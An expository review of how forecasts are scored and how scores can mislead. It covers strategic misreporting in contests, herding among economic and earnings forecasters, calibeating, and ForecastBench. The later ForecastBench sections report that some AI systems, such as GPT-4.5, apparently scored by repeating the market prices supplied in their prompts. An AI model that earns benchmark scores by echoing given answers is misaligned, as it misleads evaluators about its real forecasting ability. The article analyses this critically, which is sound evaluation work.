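A second version holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, honesty is still optimal, because a better chance in any one lottery means a better chance overall. The most accurate forecaster becomes nearly certain to win as the number of events grows, but this can take a very large number of events. With 100 events, a perfect forecaster competing against 99 terrible ones expects to win two lotteries, while at least one of the terrible ones will probably win four or more.

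Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events this version needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters. They propose a single draw at the end instead, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e<sup>ηT</sup>, where T is its total score and η is a small number chosen by the organiser. Forecasters may still gain by misreporting slightly, but at η = 0.0025 none has a reason to report more than one percentage point away from its belief.

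The number of events needed now grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, which is the best possible rate even without strategic behaviour. The guarantees still require many events. Suppose the organiser of a contest with 100 forecasters wants a 95% chance of picking one whose average squared error in probability is within 0.1 of the best. The formulas in the paper give about 444,000 events for the separate lotteries and 166,000 for the single draw. If everyone could be trusted to be honest, the organiser could simply pick the top scorer after about 1,500 events. These are worst-case figures, and a real contest might need far fewer.

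When events are correlated, winning a particular one of the separate lotteries can matter more under one election result than another, which again gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee for the single draw to events that come in related groups, such as local elections in the same state. The number of events required grows with the square of the group size, so groups of ten need 100 times as many events as independent events would. If all the questions depend on a single hidden cause, no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster, however many questions there are.

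An organiser who only wants a good combined forecast may not need each contestant to be honest. In a model by Lichtendahl and others, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues, who cite this model, reply that better methods of combining forecasts usually outperform a simple average and can use honest reports.

### Answering only the easy questions

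A forecaster can look skilled because of which questions they answer, even when no prize is at stake. Part of the expected Brier score depends only on how unpredictable the questions are, and two forecasters share that part only if they answer the same questions.

Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who answers only the rare-event questions, saying 5% each time, gets an expected score of 0.0475 (lower is better) without knowing anything beyond the base rate. A second forecaster answers all 100 questions. It also says 5% on the rare events, but knows enough about the others to score 0.15 on them instead of the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%. Its average is 0.099, about twice as bad as the first forecaster's.

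The correction is to compare forecasters on the same questions, or to subtract each forecaster's score from that of a reference forecast on each question it answered. With the base rate as the reference, the first forecaster gains nothing and the second gains 0.10 on each of 50 questions, a total of 5. Adding up the gains is safer than averaging them, because a forecaster can raise its average by answering only the few questions it knows most about. In a total, skipping a question counts the same as repeating the reference. (ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, adjusts for the difficulty of the questions instead.)

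### Pooling places with different base rates

A reference forecast that is too crude can create false skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so the most anyone can do is learn each island's climate. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 80% of days on one island and 20% on the other. A forecaster who always gives each island its own percentage has a Brier score of 0.16 on both.

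If the tester pools the two islands, the temperature is above zero on half of all days, and the reference forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster then has a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, although it can't tell one day from another on either island. This false skill increases as the difference between the climates grows.

The tester can correct this by calculating the reference score from each island's own base rate. That score is also 0.16, so the skill is zero. Another fix is to use an event that is equally common on every island, such as a day warmer than that island's median.

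Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, covering 25 winters across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how often forecast and observed rain coincide after allowing for hits expected by chance. Pooling the whole country gave a score of 0.415, while scoring places with similar rainfall frequencies separately and then averaging gave about 0.28. Part of the difference arose because the pooled score gave more weight to wetter places, where the forecasts were better.

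Forecasting benchmarks that mix topics can have the same problem. Li and colleagues measured language models' skill relative to the overall frequency of "yes". Some of that skill could come from knowing that certain kinds of question rarely resolve "yes", without any insight into the individual events. Hamill and Juras recommend checking that climatological forecasts score zero on any skill measure before using it.

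### Judging only the extreme cases

People often pay attention to forecasts only after a disaster. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, for example, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour forecasters who always predict calamity. If a tester scores yes/no storm forecasts only on days with a storm, a forecaster who says 100% every day earns a perfect score.

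The effect is less obvious when the forecast is a quantity. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part, and outcomes average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster reports the predictable part, and the "extremist" reports the predictable part plus 2.5. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

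An outcome as large as 2 is usually partly due to chance, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the ideal forecast is 1.33 too low on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

Selecting cases by the forecast rather than the outcome avoids this problem. Among the cases where the extremist forecasts 3, the outcomes average 0.5, which reveals the bias. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to emphasise extremes fairly when forecasters give only a single number. If they give probabilities, the tester can use a weighted proper scoring rule. One such rule calculates a Brier score for the forecast probability that the outcome will exceed each possible threshold, and gives more weight to the scores at high thresholds.

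The tester has to fix the weights in advance and count every case, including those where nothing extreme happened. Suppose all the weight is on the threshold of 1.64, and both forecasters in the simulation allow correctly for the size of the random part. The ideal forecaster's expected Brier score is then about 0.04. The extremist, who gives an average probability of 80% to an event that happens 5% of the time, scores about 0.63.

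## Why forecasters stay close to the consensus

Economists and company analysts often publish very similar forecasts. If twenty forecasts of economic growth all lie between 1.8% and 2.2%, the forecasters may have read the same statistics and used similar methods without copying each other. They may also have learned from each other. An analyst who expected 4% has good reason to lower that forecast after finding out that well-informed colleagues expect 2%. The analyst's own evidence still makes the revised forecast higher than it would otherwise have been.

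Herding means reporting a number closer to the consensus (the average or median of the published forecasts) than one's own best estimate, and so holding back private information. Anti-herding means reporting a number further from the consensus than one's own best estimate.

Honest learning from others can also hide information when people can only make coarse choices, such as "buy" or "sell". If two analysts have already said "buy", a third whose own evidence points weakly to "sell" may reasonably follow them, and a fourth then learns nothing from the third. Economists call this an informational cascade. It is less of a problem with numerical forecasts, which can reflect even weak evidence.

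### Trying to look well informed

A forecaster with a reputation to protect may prefer sharing a mistake with others to being wrong alone. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this in 1990 with people who make decisions one after another. Able people receive correlated signals about the truth and less able people receive unrelated noise, so observers take agreement as a sign of ability. Someone who privately disagrees with an earlier decision may therefore follow it anyway.

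Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that reputation can pull a forecaster towards the public forecast even when there are no other forecasters to agree with. In their model, the outcome follows a normal distribution around a public forecast m. The forecaster also receives a private signal y, which is the outcome plus a normally distributed error. Let ν be the precision of the public forecast (1 divided by its error variance) and τ the precision of the signal. The honest forecast averages the two, weighted by precision:

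h = (τy + νm) ÷ (τ + ν).

Suppose the public forecast of growth is 2%, the private signal is 4%, and both have a standard error of one percentage point. The honest forecast is 3%.

The audience wants to know how good the forecaster's private signals are, so it later compares the outcome with the signal it thinks the forecaster had. If it expects an honest forecast, it can work back from 3% to a signal of 4%. But the forecaster itself expects growth of 3%, so it expects its signal to look a full point too high. If it reports 2.5% instead, the audience will infer a signal of 3%, which is the forecaster's best guess of the outcome. In general, if k = τ ÷ (τ + ν) is the honest weight on the signal, the forecaster does best to report

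d = k²y + (1 − k²)m.

In the example, this cuts the weight on the private signal from one half to one quarter. The forecast is less accurate, but the forecaster seems to have had a better signal.

An audience that expects this shading can work back from the forecast of 2.5% to the signal of 4%, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium lets the audience recover the signal exactly. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether its signal was above or below the public forecast. In the example, the audience would treat these two reports as forecasts of 2.56% and 1.44%. These forecasts are no longer shaded towards 2%, but the desire to look like a good forecaster has made them less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.68 against 0.50 for honest forecasts. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and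 Sørensen, 2011) mentions a sample of London garbage men who, according to *The Economist*, were surprisingly good at forecasting the economy, and who presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect.

The argument assumes that forecasters don't know their own ability better than the audience does. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate how far their estimates are from the public forecast, because well-informed people's estimates vary more around it. The incentive to stay close to the public forecast also disappears if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters only by how far their forecasts are from the outcome. Forecasters then do best by reporting their true estimates, as they do under a proper scoring rule.

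A winner-take-all contest pushes forecasts apart instead, because a contestant who moves away from the consensus has fewer rivals to share the prize with. With very many contestants, the equilibrium weight on the private signal in this example is 0.618, so a contestant with a signal of 4% reports 3.24%. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model and find that forecasters are honest only when the motives exactly balance.

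### How often forecasts overshoot

Since nobody can see a forecaster's private estimate, a test for herding has to work from the published forecasts and the outcomes. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed the test that most later studies use. It has three steps:

1. Take the forecasts that were above the consensus when they were published, and find the share that turned out higher than the outcome.
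2. Take the forecasts that were below the consensus, and find the share that turned out lower than the outcome.
3. Average the two shares to get a statistic called S.

An honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the consensus was, so S should be 0.5. A herding forecaster whose private estimate is above the consensus lowers it towards the consensus before publishing. This makes the published forecast less likely to overshoot the outcome, so S falls below 0.5. Anti-herding raises S above 0.5.

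The table applies the test to Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, using the numbers from the growth example and treating the public forecast as the consensus.

| Forecaster's behaviour | Forecast after a 4% signal | S |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.00% | 0.50 |
| Shades for an audience that expects honesty | 2.50% | 0.35 |
| Reveals only "above" or "below" | 2.56% | 0.51 |
| Competes against very many rivals | 3.24% | 0.57 |

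The third row shows a limitation. When the audience is too sophisticated to be fooled, reputation still destroys information, but S barely moves.

Shared information doesn't distort the test. Forecasters who read the same data may publish almost identical numbers, but each number is still equally likely to be too high or too low. A shock that hits everyone mostly cancels out. In 1998, German company earnings came in well below what analysts expected, so 86% of their above-consensus forecasts overshot, but only 18.5% of their below-consensus forecasts undershot. S, the average of the two, was 0.523. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) reports these figures and notes that systematic optimism cancels in the same way. Large common errors tend to pull S towards 0.5, so the test is more likely to miss a real bias than to indicate a false one.

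### What professional forecasters do

Bernhardt and colleagues applied their test to US analysts' earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found anti-herding, meaning that the forecasts tended to overshoot the consensus in the direction of the analysts' private information. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information when forecasting earnings.

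Naujoks and colleagues found the same pattern in 77,279 earnings forecasts by German analysts from 1994 to 2005. S was 0.583 overall and ranged from 0.523 to 0.599 in individual years. Honest forecasts would give 0.5, so an S of 0.583 doesn't mean that 58% of the forecasts were exaggerated. S was 0.610 for companies with more than 45 analysts and 0.564 for those with 20 or fewer. Anti-herding also appeared in forecasts for companies on the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for technology shares, during the dot-com bubble, when many people believed that analysts were following each other.

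Results for forecasts of economic growth are more varied. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, calculated S from 226,851 forecasts by 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries. For growth in the current year, S was significantly above 0.5 in about 20 countries and significantly below in about ten. For growth in the following year, it was above 0.5 in about 30 and below in about five.

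| Country | S, current year | S, following year |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.598 | 0.607 |
| United States | 0.551 | 0.535 |
| United Kingdom | 0.543 | 0.599 |
| Italy | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| Brazil | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| Mexico | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Turkey | 0.456 | 0.467 |
| Estonia | 0.428 | 0.419 |

Most of the countries with apparent herding were emerging economies, but S was not significantly related to income per head. Some emerging economies, such as Indonesia and Bulgaria, showed strong anti-herding. Rülke and colleagues think that crises matter more. Their index counts how many of six kinds of crisis, such as a banking crisis or a currency crash, a country had in a given year. Each additional kind was associated with an S about 0.07 lower, so two would be enough to turn average anti-herding into herding.

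Crises explain only about 1% of the variation in S, however, and herding isn't the only possible reason for the link. Naujoks and colleagues point out that S also falls below 0.5 if forecasters adjust too slowly from the last known figure, and that could easily happen when an economy is changing fast. Mexico's results are also hard to explain by a general reluctance to stand out, since its forecasters appear to herd when forecasting the current year and anti-herd when forecasting the next.

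Anti-herding doesn't require a formal contest. Rülke and colleagues cite a model in which regular buyers of forecasts choose whoever has been most accurate over a long period, while occasional buyers choose whoever did best last time. If there are enough occasional buyers, an unusual forecast can be worth making even though it will probably be wrong, because the forecaster won't share the new customers if it turns out to be right.

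The evidence on exchange rates is mixed but leans towards anti-herding. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. They ran two kinds of test for each combination of forecaster, currency and horizon. The first, a regression version of the Bernhardt test, checks whether forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high or too low. With this test, they found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, anti-herding in about 31% and herding in about 18%.

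The other test classifies forecasters as herding if those above the consensus later revise their forecasts down. Allayioti and Garratt found herding in 86% of cases when they used the consensus from the same month as the original forecast, but in 44% when they used an older consensus, which the forecasters could have seen.

### Why the studies disagree

Random errors can make the same forecasters appear to herd on one test and anti-herd on another. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows this with a model in which forecasters ignore each other's forecasts. Suppose the public forecast of growth is 2%, nobody has private information, and each forecaster randomly adds or subtracts half a point. The consensus is 2%. If the outcome has a standard deviation of one point, a forecast of 2.5% has a 69% chance of being too high, so S is 0.69 and the forecasters appear to anti-herd.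 Next month they make new random errors, so those who said 2.5% now say 2% on average, and they appear to herd on the revision test.

Noise could plausibly explain the exchange-rate results. At a one-month horizon, the typical error of the consensus was 30% to 53% larger, depending on the currency, than that of a forecast of no change. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that the forecasters differ mainly because of different views and random error.

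Clements also explains why the revision test depends so much on which consensus is used. Each forecaster's private signal contains some error, most of which averages out in the consensus. When new data arrive, each forecaster learns how wrong its own signal was and revises towards the earlier consensus, even if it has never seen that consensus. If the test assumes that forecasters knew the consensus, it will count this ordinary learning as herding.

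For the same reason, an S above 0.5 doesn't prove that forecasters are exaggerating on purpose. S measures only the direction of their bias relative to the consensus, and an analyst who sincerely overrates their own research will overshoot just as often as one who wants to stand out.

Clements applied several tests to US growth and inflation forecasts from 1981 to 2013 and found no support for herding. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which doesn't publish the names behind individual forecasts. This anonymity removes much of the reputational motive to herd, so the result may not carry over to forecasters who publish under their own names.

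Other studies do find herding among analysts. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied recommendations to buy or sell shares instead of earnings forecasts. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst moved away from the consensus than towards it, which suggests that investors expected analysts to herd and gave less weight to their agreement. An analyst can therefore exaggerate in earnings forecasts and still herd in recommendations, where there are only a few options. *Do financial analysts herd* tests how the spread of earnings forecasts changes with the number of analysts, and finds an incentive to herd in those forecasts too. That is harder to reconcile with the results of Bernhardt and colleagues, although an incentive to herd is not the same as a bias in the published forecasts.

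### What herding does to an average

Averaging helps because different people's errors partly cancel. If n forecasts each have error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second part. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of forecasters is no better than two independent ones.

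Herding raises the correlation because every forecaster puts more weight on the same public forecast. Suppose each of n forecasters gives a weight F to its own signal and 1 − F to the public forecast. The signals have independent errors, but the error in the public forecast is common to everyone. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

F² ÷ (nτ) + (1 − F)² ÷ ν.

The table uses the precisions from the growth example, τ = ν = 1.

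| Behaviour | Weight on own signal | Correlation of errors | Error of one forecaster | Error of an average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding (audience expects honesty) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.564 |
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.255 |
| Anti-herding (contest) | 0.618 | 0.28 | 0.528 | 0.154 |

Herding makes an individual forecast 25% worse by this measure but more than doubles the error of the average. Anti-herding makes individual forecasts slightly worse and the average considerably better. Even honest forecasters each include the public forecast in their own, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Anti-herders exaggerate their differences from the public forecast, which partly corrects for this, as in the model by Lichtendahl and others.

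Someone who knows the weight F can get a smaller error than any of these averages by removing the public forecast from each report, averaging the private signals that remain, and adding the public forecast back once. With 50 forecasters, the error would be about 0.02 in all three cases. Users rarely know the weight, and it probably differs between forecasters.

Herding can also make a crowd look more certain than it should be. In this example, the herding forecasts are spread half as widely as the honest ones, although their average is less accurate. Rülke and colleagues warn that if forecasters herd during crises, surveys will understate how much they really disagree when policymakers most want to know.

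### Correlated errors among language models

Language models can make correlated errors even when reputation plays no role. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for probabilities on prediction-market questions. Averaging their forecasts did not cancel enough of the errors to make the result useful. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

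Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn a weight for each model. The weighted combination scored 0.241 on the 94 questions. It also separated "yes" questions from "no" questions better, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.50 for the simple average. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were from the other models', but at only −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

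With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. Some of the improvement in the Brier score may come from less extreme forecasts. A formula that used only the difference between two models' answers scored 0.243, and its probabilities always stay between 27% and 73%.

The models answered separately and without searching the internet, so they couldn't have been following each other or a current market price. Any errors they shared more likely came from similar training data.

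## Copying public forecasts, and how well it scores

A forecaster who copies a public forecast gets the same calibration, refinement and overall score as the source. This makes a copier harder to catch than a forecaster who uses forecast hedging. Hedging produces calibrated forecasts that don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, so a poor Brier score reveals the hedger. Someone who copies a good market gets a good Brier score, because the traders have already separated those events.

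Public forecasts are usually good enough for copying to work. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some important subject areas. Someone who copied these forecasts would have been just as well calibrated overall, with the same biases.

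### Correcting the source's past errors

A copier who has the source's record can beat the source without learning anything about the events. The public forecaster in the earlier example says 70% for events that happen 40% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33, which is the sum of a refinement score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and a calibration score of (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. A copier who says 40% whenever the source says 70% scores 0.24, and so beats the source by the source's calibration score.

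Nobody knows the 40% in advance, but Foster and Hart show that the copier can use the record so far instead. The copier replaces each of the source's forecasts with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the source gave that same forecast. They call this "calibeating", and it works in the long run for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses both.

The copier's first few forecasts are poor. Its second is always 0% or 100%, because it rests on a single outcome. Suppose the events in the example are independent, each with a true probability of 40%, and the copier repeats the source's 70% in its first forecast. On average, it is behind the source at first but ahead by the eighth forecast. Its expected Brier score is 0.317 over 10 forecasts, 0.253 over 100 and 0.242 over 1,000, compared with 0.33 for the source.

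The proof uses an identity for the variance. Take the n occasions when the source gave one particular forecast. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the outcome on the i-th occasion and m<sub>i</sub> the average of the first i outcomes. Then

Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>n</sub>)² = Σ(1 − 1/i)(x<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i−1</sub>)².

The left side is the total penalty for a copier who knew the final frequency from the start. The copier's actual penalty is Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i−1</sub>)², which is larger by Σ(1/i)(x<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i−1</sub>)². Since no squared error exceeds 1, the excess is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n. Over 1,000 forecasts, not knowing the final frequency adds an average of less than 0.008 per forecast to the copier's penalty.

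The copier incurs this excess separately for each distinct number the source uses. If the source makes 10,000 forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, the bound on the average excess is about 0.009. If it uses whole percentages, the bound rises to about 0.057, which could easily exceed a well-calibrated market's entire calibration score. Someone copying market prices would therefore do better to round them first, although rounding loses a little refinement.

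The method uses the source's forecasts only as labels for sorting the days, so the copier would do just as well if the source said "red day" and "blue day" instead of giving probabilities. No method can guarantee a score below the source's refinement score.

The corrected forecasts may also be miscalibrated. Suppose the source forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days, and the first 100 are dry and the last 100 wet. During the wet spell the copier's forecasts climb from 0% to nearly 50%, all far too low. Its Brier score over the whole period is still about 0.25, against 0.29 for the source. Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure that beats the source and is calibrated.

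In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that calibeating is equivalent to the standard machine learning problem of finding an algorithm whose total penalty stays close to that of the best constant forecast. The copier runs the algorithm separately for each distinct forecast the source gives. Forecasting the running frequency is one such algorithm. For the Brier score, they prove that no method's excess can grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of days.

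With several public sources, the copier can correct each one separately and then weight the corrected forecasts by their past performance. Chen and colleagues show that the extra loss in score from following N sources is only about the logarithm of N, so it matters little whether the copier follows ten markets or a hundred. The resulting forecasts score nearly as well as the best source would have after perfect correction.

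Calibeating a source under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating it under another proper rule, because the two rules can rank forecasters differently on how well they sort events. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that the simple running frequency works under every proper rule whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast, but not under every bounded proper rule.

A forecaster who has beaten the raw market price may have only adjusted it for its past errors. The gain from doing this can't reliably exceed the market's calibration score, so it is small when the market is well calibrated. A simpler way to beat a published price is to copy a newer one.

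### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence on how well copying scores in practice comes from ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024), a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series. One asked whether there would be more riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period than the recent average. The other half are market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

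Each market question comes with the platform's probability on the day the institute assembled the question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. Whether a model sees this price depends on the leaderboard. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two:

- The Baseline leaderboard is for models without tools or other enhancements, and it withholds the price.
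- The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and combinations of models, and it supplies the price.

New systems wait 50 days before joining these. In the meantime, a preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone.

Forecasters answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. On the Tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score is then the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, and a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to estimate their difficulty and the forecasters' accuracy together.

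The published number is the Brier Index, which is based on the square root of the Brier score and runs from 0 to 100. Always answering 50% earns 50, and perfect forecasts earn 100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error into the distance between forecast and outcome, which is the improper linear score from the first section. The institute takes the root only after averaging, so the incentive to exaggerate is small when there are many unrelated questions.

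The original version of ForecastBench gave copiers another advantage. Many market questions take months or years to resolve, and until then Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the latest crowd probability. Suppose the crowd says 30% throughout, and an informed forecaster submits the true probability, 60%. Until the question resolves, the informed forecaster's penalty is 0.09 and a copier's is zero. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that can look up the current crowd forecast could trivially match this standard.

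### Models that repeat the supplied price

The first ForecastBench results, from Karger and colleagues, showed that access to the market price helped language models. On the questions that people also answered, the best models all had the price. With the same basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 on market questions without the price and 0.107 with it (lower is better). Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times. Superforecasters scored 0.074 on the market questions and the public scored 0.089, so the model was less accurate than the public even with the price.

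In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any language model on the Tournament leaderboard, although several newer models had joined since its release. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and their median distance from it was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that several models, including GPT-4.5, were simply copying the prices.

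The small distances are better evidence of copying than the correlation. A forecaster who moved every price halfway towards 50% would have a correlation of 1 with the prices while matching hardly any of them. Two forecasters working separately can also have a high correlation if most questions are easy, since both will give low probabilities to unlikely events. But a forecaster working alone would rarely land within half a point of the market on uncertain questions.

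Copying also hid how fast the models were improving. The best Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when models were given the market price and by 0.036 a year when they weren't, because models without the price had much more room to improve.

### What pure copying would score

In August 2026 a writer using the name Dominus published an independent analysis of ForecastBench on a forum. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The calculation follows from the benchmark's own formula,

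index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score on all the resolved questions. On 11 August, C was 0.0769.

Someone who submitted the price from the day forecasts were due would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompts was about ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767 on the 3,175 questions that had both prices. Copying the price in the prompts would therefore have given an index of 70.93.

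| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, the top-ranked AI system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the supplied price | 0.0076 | 70.9 |

Copying the supplied price gives a market score of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. In a more careful test of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus found that 442 were significantly worse than the market after correcting for the number of tests, and none was significantly better.

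Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare them with the newer price from the due date. A perfect copy of the supplied price would be 0.0076 behind by that measure, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price in their prompts. Only systems that could search the web had a chance to find the newer price.

Without the correction for multiple tests, two forecasters were clearly ahead of the market: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it fair to read these two results uncorrected because others had singled out both beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already had a top market score on the same leaderboard. By Dominus's own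 calculation, chance alone would probably put about two forecasters clearly ahead.

The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved questions, all from one round in July 2024. The test treats these questions as independent, so if several depended on the same event, the result is less certain than the p-value implies.

Dominus also estimated how much the supplied price improves scores. The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The price raised the index in 29 of 30 such pairs of runs, and the median change across all 30 was a gain of 15.66 points. Without the price, models typically scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they typically scored 68.1, which is still less than they would have scored by copying the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

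This experiment covers only the institute's own models. Outside teams enter systems with search tools and other enhancements, and nobody has tested those systems both with and without access to the market price. Many of their forecasts are close to that price, however. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions, and another was that close on 58%.

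Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so it isn't clear what their systems saw. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster will be close to the market. Regressions that isolate the information a forecaster adds are a better guide than similarity, and the next section describes them.

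The index is a poor guide to progress because C changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were the same ones from 2024 and their lead over the market was still 0.0173. The resolved questions had become harder on average, which lowered everyone's index. The score for copying the due-date price also fell, from 76.3 to 72.3. The best AI system scored 75.8 in April, slightly worse than copying the due-date price.

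### The claim of parity with superforecasters

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi had also become the first named AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute considered Cassi's result significant because market questions often require judgement about unusual events, whereas dataset questions favour systems that can quickly look up data and calculate base rates.

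This was earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. In October 2025 it projected parity for November 2026, and in March 2026 it revised this to between March and May 2027, depending on the scoring scale. Both projections had wide margins of error.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested for a difference in accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute itself cautioned that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

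Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The criticism is fair, though it is hard to say which side the delay favours. On market questions, both sides are scored relative to the market at the time, so if markets have become more accurate since 2024, the same lead over them now takes more skill.

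The company also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, which is only partly right. In the original study, 39 superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss the questions. But each question averaged only about eight forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) gives 16 or more as the usual number for even a basic client project.

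Another objection is that some market questions are really dataset questions. "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" comes from a forecasting platform, but forecasters can answer it mostly from climate records. A high score on market questions may therefore depend less on judgement about unusual events than the institute suggested.

The most relevant complaint about the July announcement is that it didn't mention copying, which the institute had reported for GPT-4.5 nine months earlier. Good Judgment says nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or just collect market prices. Dominus's figures, published a few weeks later, partly settle this question. Copying the supplied price would leave a system about five points behind both Cassi and the superforecasters, and even copying the newer price would leave it more than three behind. Copying alone therefore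 can't explain Cassi's rank, but it could explain much of the score, with a small improvement or some luck accounting for the rest.

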